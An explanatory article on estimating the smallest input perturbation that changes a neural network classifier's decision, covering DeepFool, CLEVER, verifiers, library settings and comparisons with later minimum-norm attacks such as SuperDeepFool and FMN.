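# DeepFool and CLEVER: estimating the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's decision

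## What a minimum-perturbation measurement reports

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a neural network classifier give a different answer, even when a person comparing the two inputs sees no difference. One measure of how exposed a network is to such changes is the minimum perturbation, the length of the shortest change to a given input that alters the network's decision. The computation needed to find it exactly grows quickly with network size, so researchers approximate it. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard's *DeepFool* (2015), searches for a short change that alters the decision, so the length it returns is never shorter than the minimum. CLEVER, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a distance within which no change alters the decision, but does not guarantee that the estimate is correct.

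### Classifiers, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input, here a list of numbers such as the pixel intensities of an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class. The margin over another class is the predicted class's logit minus that class's logit. The decision changes when any of these margins falls below zero. The gradient of a margin lists how fast the margin rises as each input number increases, and backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it efficiently.

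An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that gets a different class from the original. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An untargeted search accepts any other class. A targeted search accepts only one particular class, so its shortest change is never shorter than the untargeted one. The original class may itself be wrong, which affects averages over a test set. Weng and colleagues skip images that the network already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that such images need a change of length 0 to become errors, so for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a fifth of the lengths in the average would be zero.

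"Length" needs a definition too. For a change $\delta$ with components $\delta_i$, three members of the L-p family do nearly all the work in this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

A change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L-infinity. The choice of norm also affects what the shortest change looks like. According to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, minimising L-infinity gives small changes to every input number, while minimising L1 concentrates the change on a few. The L-p ball of radius $r$ contains every input within L-p distance $r$ of the original.

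With $c(x)$ for the class that the network picks, the minimum perturbation at an input $x_0$ is

$$\Delta_p(x_0)=\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0+\delta)\neq c(x_0).$$

Image perturbations must usually also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. This constraint rules out some perturbations, so it can increase the minimum size but never decrease it.

The test case from here on is a classifier with two inputs and two classes. Its margin is $g(x,y)=4-x^2-4y^2$, which is positive inside an ellipse and negative outside, and the input to measure is (1, 0.5). The margin there is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The gradient is $(-2x,-8y)$, which at this input is (−2, −4), with an L2 norm of 4.472. The line from the input to the nearest point of the ellipse must be parallel to the gradient at that point. Solving that condition together with $g=0$ gives the point (1.111, 0.832), at a distance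 of 0.350. This distance is the true L2 minimum perturbation. I use a toy classifier because we can check a method's result against this value, which is not available for most real networks.

### What an attack proves and what a guarantee needs

An attack is an algorithm that looks for adversarial examples. A fixed-budget attack looks for any decision-changing perturbation within a preset length, while a minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, tries to find the shortest one it can. If either kind succeeds, the length of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. In the test classifier, for example, raising $y$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the margin to −0.24, which changes the decision, so the minimum perturbation is at most 0.4. A better search might find a shorter perturbation, and here one exists with length 0.350. A failed attack gives no bound, because a perturbation it didn't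 try might have changed the decision.

A claim that a system is secure against changes up to some length covers every such change, including those nobody has thought of yet. Supporting it requires a proven lower bound, a length within which no perturbation changes the decision. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to evaluate robustness, which are proving a lower bound and constructing attacks that give an upper bound. Their case study of defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, shows that relying on attacks can be badly misleading. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Hein and Andriushchenko consider formal guarantees "absolutely necessary" for a component of a system such as a self-driving car.

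A verifier is a program that supplies such proofs. It takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that no change within the radius alters the decision or returns one that does. Most verifiers exploit the structure of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but the number of on-off combinations makes the full problem hard. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) first prove that many ReLUs cannot switch anywhere inside the ball. They then give each remaining ReLU a zero-or-one variable and pass the problem to an optimisation solver. The same method can minimise the length of the change directly. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to look for formulations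 that solvers handle faster, includes the L1 version of this problem among its cases. The task is to find the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class's logit at least as large as the true class's.

Tjeng and colleagues also distinguish complete verifiers, which settle every query given enough time, from incomplete ones. An incomplete verifier checks a set of outputs somewhat larger than the network can produce. Its certificates are sound, but it leaves some robust inputs undecided.

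Repeated halving can find the minimum with a verifier that only determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used this method to evaluate Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each search started from the length of a perturbation the attack had found, used the verifier Reluplex to test smaller radii, and stopped when the gap between the proved lower bound and the best known example fell below 0.001. Even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, only 38 of 90 L-infinity searches finished. In those 38, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 in length and the proved minimum averaged 0.038. The attack did fairly well on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter because gradient descent had settled into a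 local minimum.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that Reluplex could take a few hours to handle a single input on a network with 300 hidden neurons. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, finding one for 4.38% of the images and certifying the rest. Verifiers now compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again names scalability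 and speed as the criteria for comparison.

### The exact case: a linear margin

In one situation nobody needs a solver. Suppose the margin over a rival is linear, $m(x)=w\cdot x+b$, so that its gradient is the same vector $w$ everywhere. A change $\delta$ then shifts the margin by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, and reaching the boundary means $w\cdot\delta=-m(x_0)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given length can achieve:

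$$|w\cdot\delta|\le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. Rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound of $m(x_0)/\|w\|_q$ on the length of any change that reaches the boundary.

Some change always attains that length. In L2 it runs straight against the gradient, $\delta=-m(x_0)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. In L-infinity it moves every input number by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the margin. In L1 it spends everything on the single input number with the largest weight. Since the upper bound meets the lower bound, the answer is exact:

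$$\Delta_p(x_0)=\frac{m(x_0)}{\|w\|_q}.$$

When there are several rival classes, the result is the smallest of their distances. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest score. For example, a rival with margin 1 and gradient norm 1 is at distance 1, while one with margin 2 and gradient norm 4 is closer, at distance 0.5.

The test classifier's margin is curved, so the formula is only an approximation there. It treats the margin as if the gradient at (1, 0.5) held everywhere:

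| Length of the change in | Dual norm | Dual norm of the gradient (−2, −4) | Margin 2 divided by it | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity | 4 | 0.500 | 0.366 |
| L2 | L2 | 4.472 | 0.447 | 0.350 |
| L-infinity | L1 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.272 |

All three estimates are too long. The gradient's L2 norm increases from 4.472 at the input to 7.014 at the nearest boundary point, so the margin reaches zero over a shorter distance than the formula predicts.

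### From attacks to measurements

The problem is older than deep learning, and Hein and Andriushchenko trace it to spammers rewording messages to get past filters. For neural networks, Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 as finding the closest image that the network assigns to a chosen class. They judged exact computation hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for not yet reaching the target class, and searched over the weight. For one small MNIST network, they reported an average minimum distortion of 0.058 per pixel (a root-mean-square figure, on a scale from 0 to 1), whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network.

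In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. In high dimensions, many tiny changes that push the score the same way add up to a large shift. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once, by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the training loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is exactly the most damaging L-infinity change, and it shifts the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is again the dual norm. On a model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, $\epsilon=0.25$ raised the error to 99%. On a deep network the method is a quick approximation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was never meant to find minimal changes.

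By 2015 researchers could estimate the smallest perturbation with a penalised search, which was slow, or with the fast gradient sign method, which was crude. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed both on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The search took more than 50 seconds per image. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations were on average about five times as long, relative to the image, as the search's. The paper also showed that a crude method can get the trend wrong. After further training on fast-gradient examples, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the network's gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected. This comparison relied on DeepFool's own measurements, but the shorter of two perturbations that change the decision is always closer in length to the smallest one. Weng and colleagues later objected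 more generally that any measurement made by attacking a network mixes the strength of the network with the strength of the attack.

Both methods are based on the linear formula. DeepFool applies it repeatedly, recomputing the margin and gradient at each new point until the decision changes. CLEVER uses the margin at the original input but replaces the gradient norm there with an estimate of the largest gradient norm nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko had proved that dividing the margin by the true largest norm in a ball gives a lower bound on the minimum perturbation, provided the result is capped at the ball's radius, because the margin cannot fall faster than its steepest slope. CLEVER estimates the largest norm from random samples, so its score can exceed the true minimum if the estimate is too low.

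## Running DeepFool

DeepFool starts at the original input and approximates the margin by its tangent, the linear function with the same value and gradient there. It then moves the input to the nearest point where the tangent equals zero. If the classifier still assigns the new point to the original class, DeepFool computes a new tangent there and moves again. It uses only the network's logits and their gradients, so it works on any classifier that supports backpropagation.

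### The step for two classes

With two classes there is a single margin $m$. The step from the current point $x_i$ is the exact L2 solution for a linear margin, using the value and gradient at $x_i$:

$$r_i=-\frac{m(x_i)}{\|\nabla m(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m(x_i),\qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+r_i.$$

The loop stops when the class changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then multiply this sum by $1+\eta$, with $\eta=0.02$, because the loop often converges to a point on the boundary instead of crossing it. The extra 2% is called the overshoot.

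On the test classifier, the input (1, 0.5) has margin 2 and gradient (−2, −4), whose squared norm is 20. The step is 2/20 times (2, 4), which is (0.2, 0.4), with length 0.447. The margin at the new point, (1.2, 0.9), is −0.68, so the class has changed and the loop stops after one step. The overshoot lengthens the perturbation to (0.204, 0.408), and DeepFool reports a length of 0.456. This is a valid upper bound, but larger than the true minimum of 0.350 because the margin is curved.

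DeepFool's loop repeats when it starts from (2, 1), which lies outside the ellipse. The classifier picks the other class there, so the margin is now $x^2+4y^2-4$, which equals 4 at that point.

| Steps taken | Point | Margin | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.800, 0.600) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.0375 | 0.559 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.000135 | 0.566 |

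Here each step stops just short of the boundary, so in exact arithmetic the class would never change without the overshoot. Applying the 2% overshoot after the third step brings the margin to −0.058 and the perturbation's length to 0.577, which produces an adversarial example.

### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by following the tangent down to zero and repeating from there. A classifier's margin depends on many input numbers, so its tangent equals zero on a plane (a line, in the test classifier), and DeepFool goes to the closest point on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class algorithm with the normal flow method, a version of Newton's method for problems with more unknowns than equations. They also describe the algorithm as gradient descent with an adaptive step size. Newton's method typically converges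 very fast once it is near a zero, and the margins in the table also converge fast. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

Existing convergence proofs for the normal flow method show that it reaches the boundary under suitable conditions, but not that it reaches the nearest boundary point. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to where the tangent is zero, but after the first step the current point is no longer the original input. In the example, the boundary point nearest to (2, 1) is (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558, while DeepFool is approaching a different point about 0.566 away. More iterations would not correct this, because the step shrinks to zero at any boundary point, whether or not it is the nearest.

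### Choosing among several classes

A ten-class network has nine margins, one for each rival of the predicted class. If all of them were linear, the region where the network keeps its decision would be a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and the minimum perturbation would lead straight to the nearest face. DeepFool builds such a polyhedron from the tangents at the current point and repeats these steps:

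1. Compute the margin $m_k(x_i)$ over each rival class $k$, and its gradient.
2. Divide each margin by the L2 norm of its gradient. The result is the distance to that rival's linearised boundary.
3. Choose the rival with the smallest distance and take the two-class step towards its boundary.
4. Classify the new point. Stop if the class has changed, otherwise return to step 1.

The loop ends when the predicted class changes, even if the new class is not the one DeepFool was moving toward. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) accordingly lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only. The untargeted CLEVER score is the appropriate one to compare with DeepFool's result.

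With several classes, DeepFool can also miss the minimum by changing targets between steps. Suppose the linearised boundaries of rivals A and B are at distances 0.5 and 0.6. DeepFool steps towards A. If A's margin falls more slowly than the linearisation predicted, B may now be closer, and the next step goes towards B. The total perturbation still includes the step towards A, so it may be longer than one aimed at B from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy for this reason and say that it is "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". They add that when the input is already close to one boundary, the algorithm behaves as it does with two classes and has the same guarantee of convergence.

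### Other norms

To measure perturbations in another L-p norm, DeepFool uses the dual norm in two places. It chooses the rival with the smallest $m_k(x_i)/\|\nabla m_k(x_i)\|_q$, and it takes the shortest step in L-p to that rival's linearised boundary. Writing $g$ for the gradient of the chosen margin $m$, the step is

$$r_i=-\frac{m(x_i)}{\|g\|_q^q}\,|g|^{q-1}\odot\operatorname{sign}(g),$$

where the absolute value, the power and the product $\odot$ apply to each component separately. For $p=2$ this is the earlier step. For L-infinity, $q$ is 1 and the step becomes $-m(x_i)\operatorname{sign}(g)/\|g\|_1$, which moves every input number by the same amount. It has the same form as a fast gradient sign step, except that the margin sets its size.

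The formula breaks down for L1, where $q$ is infinite, but the linear problem still has an exact solution, which changes only the input number with the largest absolute gradient component. The Torchattacks library's code for FAB, a later minimum-norm attack, handles L1 this way when it looks for the nearest linearised boundary, dividing each margin by the largest absolute component of the gradient. On images, plain DeepFool steps in L1 can stall. A pixel can only move until it reaches 0 or 1, and if its gradient component is still the largest, the next step pushes on the same pixel again and has no effect.

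On the test classifier, DeepFool needs only one step in either norm. The L-infinity step is (0.333, 0.333), which gives a margin of −0.556, and DeepFool returns a size of 0.340 after overshoot. The L1 step is (0, 0.5), which gives a margin of −1, and the size after overshoot is 0.510. The L2 perturbation found earlier also gives valid upper bounds in these norms, but they are looser, at 0.408 for L-infinity and 0.612 for L1. It's therefore worth running the version of DeepFool that matches the norm being reported.

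### Settings and library defaults

Several software libraries include DeepFool, and their implementations differ. Foolbox has separate L2 and L-infinity versions, and ARES supports both norms. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers DeepFool on its own and as one of the standard attacks in its AutoAttack, a set of attacks that look for adversarial examples within a preset perturbation size. CleverHans, an older library, has L2 code short enough for readers to see how it handles edge cases.

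| Library | Classes considered | Iteration limit | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 10 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 100 | 0.000001 |
| CleverHans | 10 | 50 | 0.02 |
| ARES | all | 50 | 0.02 |

Papernot and colleagues warn that a good benchmark result may come from a weak implementation of the attack rather than a robust model. They ask researchers to report the library version, the attack and the value of every setting.

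It is better to run DeepFool on logits than on probabilities, because the softmax can flatten the gradients when the network is confident. Foolbox uses logits by default and also offers cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability. A margin built from log-probabilities gives the same steps as one built from logits, apart from rounding, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A margin built from raw probabilities has the same boundary but different linear approximations, so the steps change.

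**Number of classes.** Each class that DeepFool considers adds a gradient to compute at every iteration. The usual limit of ten includes every class in MNIST or CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, CleverHans compares the top class with only the next nine, though it ranks the classes again at each iteration. According to Foolbox's documentation, a small number is usually sufficient and much faster. However, an ignored class can have the nearest boundary despite its low score, if the gap between its score and the top score changes quickly with the input. DeepFool then returns a longer perturbation than it could have found, though its length is still an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. Rerunning a sample of images with 50 or 100 classes can show whether the perturbations get shorter. ARES computes the gradients of all the logits, so its documentation restricts the attack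 to tasks with few classes.

An overshoot of 0.02 adds 2% to every length, before any clipping. The much smaller default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox removes almost all of that, so results from two libraries can differ by about 2% on the same network even when both are correct. The smaller value suits measurement, provided that the class does change, but it leaves the perturbed input extremely close to the boundary, where rounding can undo the change. Saving an image with 8 bits per colour value moves each value by up to about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Papernot and colleagues note that some adversarial perturbations are too small for an 8-bit image to represent. An overshoot of 0.02 is safer if the change of class has to survive saving, but even that may not be enough.

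The overshoot also doesn't guarantee that the loop ends early. CleverHans applies it only after the loop. Its code adds 0.00001 to the margin at each step to keep the steps from vanishing at the boundary. With this addition, the run from (2, 1) crosses the boundary on the fourth step.

Most DeepFool runs take only a few iterations, so an iteration limit of 50 or 100 adds no computation on easy inputs. If a run reaches the limit, something is usually preventing the steps from working, and just raising the limit may hide the cause.

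**Clipping.** A perturbation that takes pixels below 0 or above 1 doesn't produce a real adversarial example, so the result has to be clipped to the valid range. CleverHans clips after each step and again after the overshoot. Clipping during the loop matters because a clipped step can fall short of the boundary. Suppose the second input of the test classifier can't exceed 0.7. The first step from (1, 0.5) then ends at (1.2, 0.7), where the margin is still 0.6, instead of at (1.2, 0.9). The next step only lowers the margin to 0.51, because the gradient points mostly along the input that can no longer move. DeepFool computes each step without accounting for the limits, so it can need many more iterations and end with a longer perturbation than necessary.

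The clipping limits have to match the scale of the model's input. CleverHans uses 0 and 1 by default, but a network that expects pixel values from 0 to 255, or values with the average image subtracted, needs different limits. The recorded length should be that of the final clipped input minus the original, because the running sum of steps inside the loop may include movement that the clipping removed.

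**Misclassified inputs.** Libraries differ in how they treat images that the network already misclassifies. CleverHans uses the model's own prediction as the reference, so these images get a perturbation of positive length. ARES returns them unchanged, so the length is 0. Weng and colleagues leave them out when they evaluate CLEVER, so the average covers only correctly classified images. All three conventions can be reasonable, but they give different averages. To compare DeepFool with CLEVER, it makes sense to leave misclassified images out of both and report the accuracy separately.

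If DeepFool reaches the iteration limit without changing the class, the distance from the original input to the last point does not give an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the class. CleverHans returns failed and successful inputs in one batch without marking which are which, and only logs the number of successes. It also doesn't classify the inputs again after the overshoot and final clipping. The remedy is to run the classifier on everything the library returns and keep only the perturbation lengths for inputs whose class has changed.

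Dropping failed runs can make the average too low, because their inputs may be the most robust. It's better to report the number of failures and the median perturbation length, counting each failure as longer than every successful perturbation. The median stays usable as long as fewer than half the runs fail. Running another attack on the failed inputs can supply the missing upper bounds.

### The 2015 experiments

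Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported lengths relative to the size of the image. For a test set $D$ and DeepFool perturbations $\hat r(x)$, their average robustness is

$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

A value of 0.20 means that the perturbation was on average a fifth as long as the image, when both are treated as vectors. For the test input (1, 0.5), whose length is 1.118, the reported 0.456 becomes 0.408. Dividing by the image's length makes datasets with different image sizes easier to compare, but it also makes the result depend on preprocessing and brightness, so the same perturbation gets a smaller value on a brighter image. These averages can't be compared with CLEVER scores, which are absolute distances, unless the images' lengths are also known. The averages include images that the network misclassified, because the formula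 takes the predicted class as the reference and covers the whole test set.

The experiments covered six networks. The MNIST networks were a small convolutional network called LeNet and a fully connected network. The CIFAR-10 networks were another LeNet and a larger convolutional network called Network in Network. The ImageNet networks were CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, both pre-trained. The table gives each method's average robustness estimate, with the time per image in brackets.

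| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method | Penalised search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
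| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a 2015 laptop, and the ImageNet times from different hardware. DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast as the penalised search on every network where both ran, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter on average. The paper describes its results as the first quantitative robustness measurements of leading ImageNet classifiers. It says that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool them, although the GoogLeNet average in the table is closer to 500 times smaller.

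The comparison with the fast gradient sign method favors DeepFool in two ways. First, the fast gradient sign method needs a step size, and the paper used a single size for each dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Many images would have changed class with a smaller step, so choosing the size separately for each image would have reduced the average perturbation. Second, the method is designed for the L-infinity norm, while the table measures L2. When the paper repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparison in L-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but by a smaller factor. On the MNIST LeNet, the average was 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 5. On the CIFAR-10 LeNet, the averages were 0.015 and 0.028.

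These experiments showed that DeepFool found shorter perturbations than the two alternatives and was fast enough for large networks. They could not show how close it came to the true minimum, because nobody knew the minimum for these networks. The trade-off between speed and accuracy remained in 2023, when *Revisiting DeepFool*, which Moosavi-Dezfooli co-wrote, described the existing ways of measuring minimal L2 robustness as either computationally demanding or not very accurate.

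The experimenters also trained each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool's perturbed images alone, for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the earlier learning rate. This raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and that of Network in Network by about 40%. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method instead sometimes lowered robustness. Network in Network's test error was 11.2% after training on DeepFool's images, 21.2% after training on fast gradient sign images, and 11.5% after training on clean images.

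The proposed explanation was that the fast gradient sign method changes images too much. To test it, the experimenters multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training networks on the perturbed images. The resulting networks were less robust than those trained with the original perturbations. Some of the enlarged perturbations change the digit itself, turning a "1" into something like a "7", so the training label becomes wrong. These results support the explanation, but the experimenters used DeepFool both to generate the training images and to measure robustness. A network can learn to resist one attack's perturbations and remain vulnerable to smaller ones that another attack would find, and the experimenters did not test the networks with a stronger attack that could have ruled this out.

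The comparison in which the fast gradient sign method exaggerated a gain in robustness and missed an initial loss came from a further experiment. The experimenters again trained Network in Network on fast-gradient images, this time with the learning rate cut by 90%, and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method after each extra epoch. They divided each method's results by its value for the original network, which removed the constant difference in perturbation length and left only the trend. An upper bound that is too long by the same factor everywhere would still rank networks correctly. The fast gradient sign method got the trend wrong because this factor changed as the network trained.

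## Measuring how far DeepFool overshoots the minimum

On the test classifier, DeepFool returns a length of 0.456, which is 30% longer than the true minimum of 0.350. The gradients are exact, so the excess comes from how DeepFool uses them. DeepFool can stop some way beyond the boundary, which is easy to correct. It can also move toward the wrong part of the boundary, which is harder.

### Stopping too late and aiming wrong

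DeepFool's single step from (1, 0.5) ends at (1.2, 0.9), well inside the other class's region, so a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also have changed the class. A line search finds this shorter perturbation by moving back towards the original input until the class changes. On the test classifier, the change occurs 79% of the way along the step, which reduces the perturbation's length from 0.447 (before overshoot) to 0.353.

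The remaining error is in the perturbation's direction. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise sliding its endpoint along the boundary would make it shorter. The margin's gradient is also perpendicular to the boundary, so the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the boundary shows how far off the direction is. For the shortened perturbation, this angle is about 7 degrees, which accounts for the difference between its length of 0.353 and the minimum of 0.350.

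Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, a later version of *Revisiting DeepFool*, add a projection step that corrects the direction. Let $\tilde x$ be the point where DeepFool stopped and $w$ the gradient of the margin there. The new point is

$$x=x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The formula keeps only the part of the perturbation that runs along the gradient. In the example, the perturbation is (0.2, 0.4) and the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is parallel to (1, 3), so the projection is (0.14, 0.42), with length 0.443. This shorter perturbation still changes the class. A line search along this direction reduces the length to 0.350, which matches the true minimum to three decimals. The projection reduces the length by only 0.004, so most of the improvement comes from the line search.

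A projection can also shorten the perturbation too much. From (2, 1), DeepFool ends at a boundary point 0.566 away, while the true minimum is 0.558. The perturbation is about 12 degrees from the boundary's normal at that point, so projecting it onto the normal cuts its length to 0.554, and the class reverts to the original. SuperDeepFool therefore runs DeepFool again from the projected point, which brings the length to 0.559, and a second round brings it to 0.558. The loop ends when a projected point has the new class.

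Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary, and repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero. They have no proof for alternating the two operations. Also, the smallest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but a perturbation that does so isn't necessarily the smallest, because it may reach a more distant part of the boundary at the same angle.

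The test classifier needs no projection in the L1 and L-infinity norms. A line search along DeepFool's perturbations gives 0.366 in L1 and 0.272 in L-infinity, both equal to the true minimum. The best directions in these norms depend only on the signs of the gradient's components and the position of the largest one, and these don't change between the input and the boundary here.

### Both errors on real networks

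Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for both errors in a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 images, multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by factors below 1 and counted how many still changed the class. Shrinking a minimum perturbation at all stops it from changing the class, so the count should fall sharply just below 1. With DeepFool it fell sharply only near 0.9. The usual 2% overshoot would explain a fall at about 0.98, so much of the excess must come from steps that went too far.

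For the direction, they shrank each perturbation back to the boundary and computed the cosine of its angle with the gradient. A cosine of 1 means a right-angled approach. DeepFool's cosines did not gather near 1, while SuperDeepFool's were more concentrated there. A second measurement, taken at the point where each attack stopped, compared three networks:

| Network (CIFAR-10) | DeepFool's cosine | SuperDeepFool's cosine |
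|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

DeepFool's perturbations point in a good direction on the small LeNet and a poor one on the two larger networks. A low cosine is a sign that a shorter perturbation exists nearby, but it doesn't show how much shorter. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would mean that the perturbation was nearly five times too long, whereas DeepFool's perturbations on the WideResNet are about two to three times as long as those of the best attacks.

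On the same small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 length of 0.15 and took 14 gradient computations per image, while SuperDeepFool's had a median of 0.10 and took 32. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other projection schedules. One projection after every DeepFool step gave 0.13, three projections after every step gave 0.14, and one projection after every three steps gave 0.11. They guess that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary, so it works better to reach the boundary first and then project once.

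### How other attacks search

DeepFool stops at the first point that changes the class. Most later minimum-norm attacks start from such a point and keep searching for a smaller perturbation. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, group these attacks by how they search.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, is a penalised search. It is slow because it searches for a good penalty weight for each image and reruns the whole optimisation for every weight it tries.

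DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) holds the perturbation at a set length instead of using such a weight, and turns the perturbation towards the direction that most raises the loss. It then shortens the perturbation slightly if the class has changed and lengthens it if not. The perturbed point repeatedly crosses the boundary and drifts along it towards the input.

Pintor and colleagues' attack, FMN, extends this idea from L2 to other norms. It treats the set length as a maximum, so the perturbation may be shorter. It also uses the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. It first estimates the length with the linear formula, and its steps get smaller over time to damp the oscillation.

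FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is the attack most similar to DeepFool. Both approximate the boundary as linear at each step, but FAB biases the step towards the original input and continues after the class first changes. ALMA, another L2 attack in these comparisons, is a penalised search that adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs.

Pintor and colleagues describe DeepFool as fast but unable to reach competitive solutions, and they don't report its distances. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report distances for all these attacks, including DeepFool, on the same networks. The table gives the median L2 length of the perturbations. The MNIST network was trained with a method designed to make it provably robust. Both ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s, and one was adversarially trained, meaning its training images included adversarial examples.

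| Attack | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained | Gradients per image (ImageNet, standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | mostly failed | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 3.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 1.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
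| ALMA | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 1.37 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 37 |

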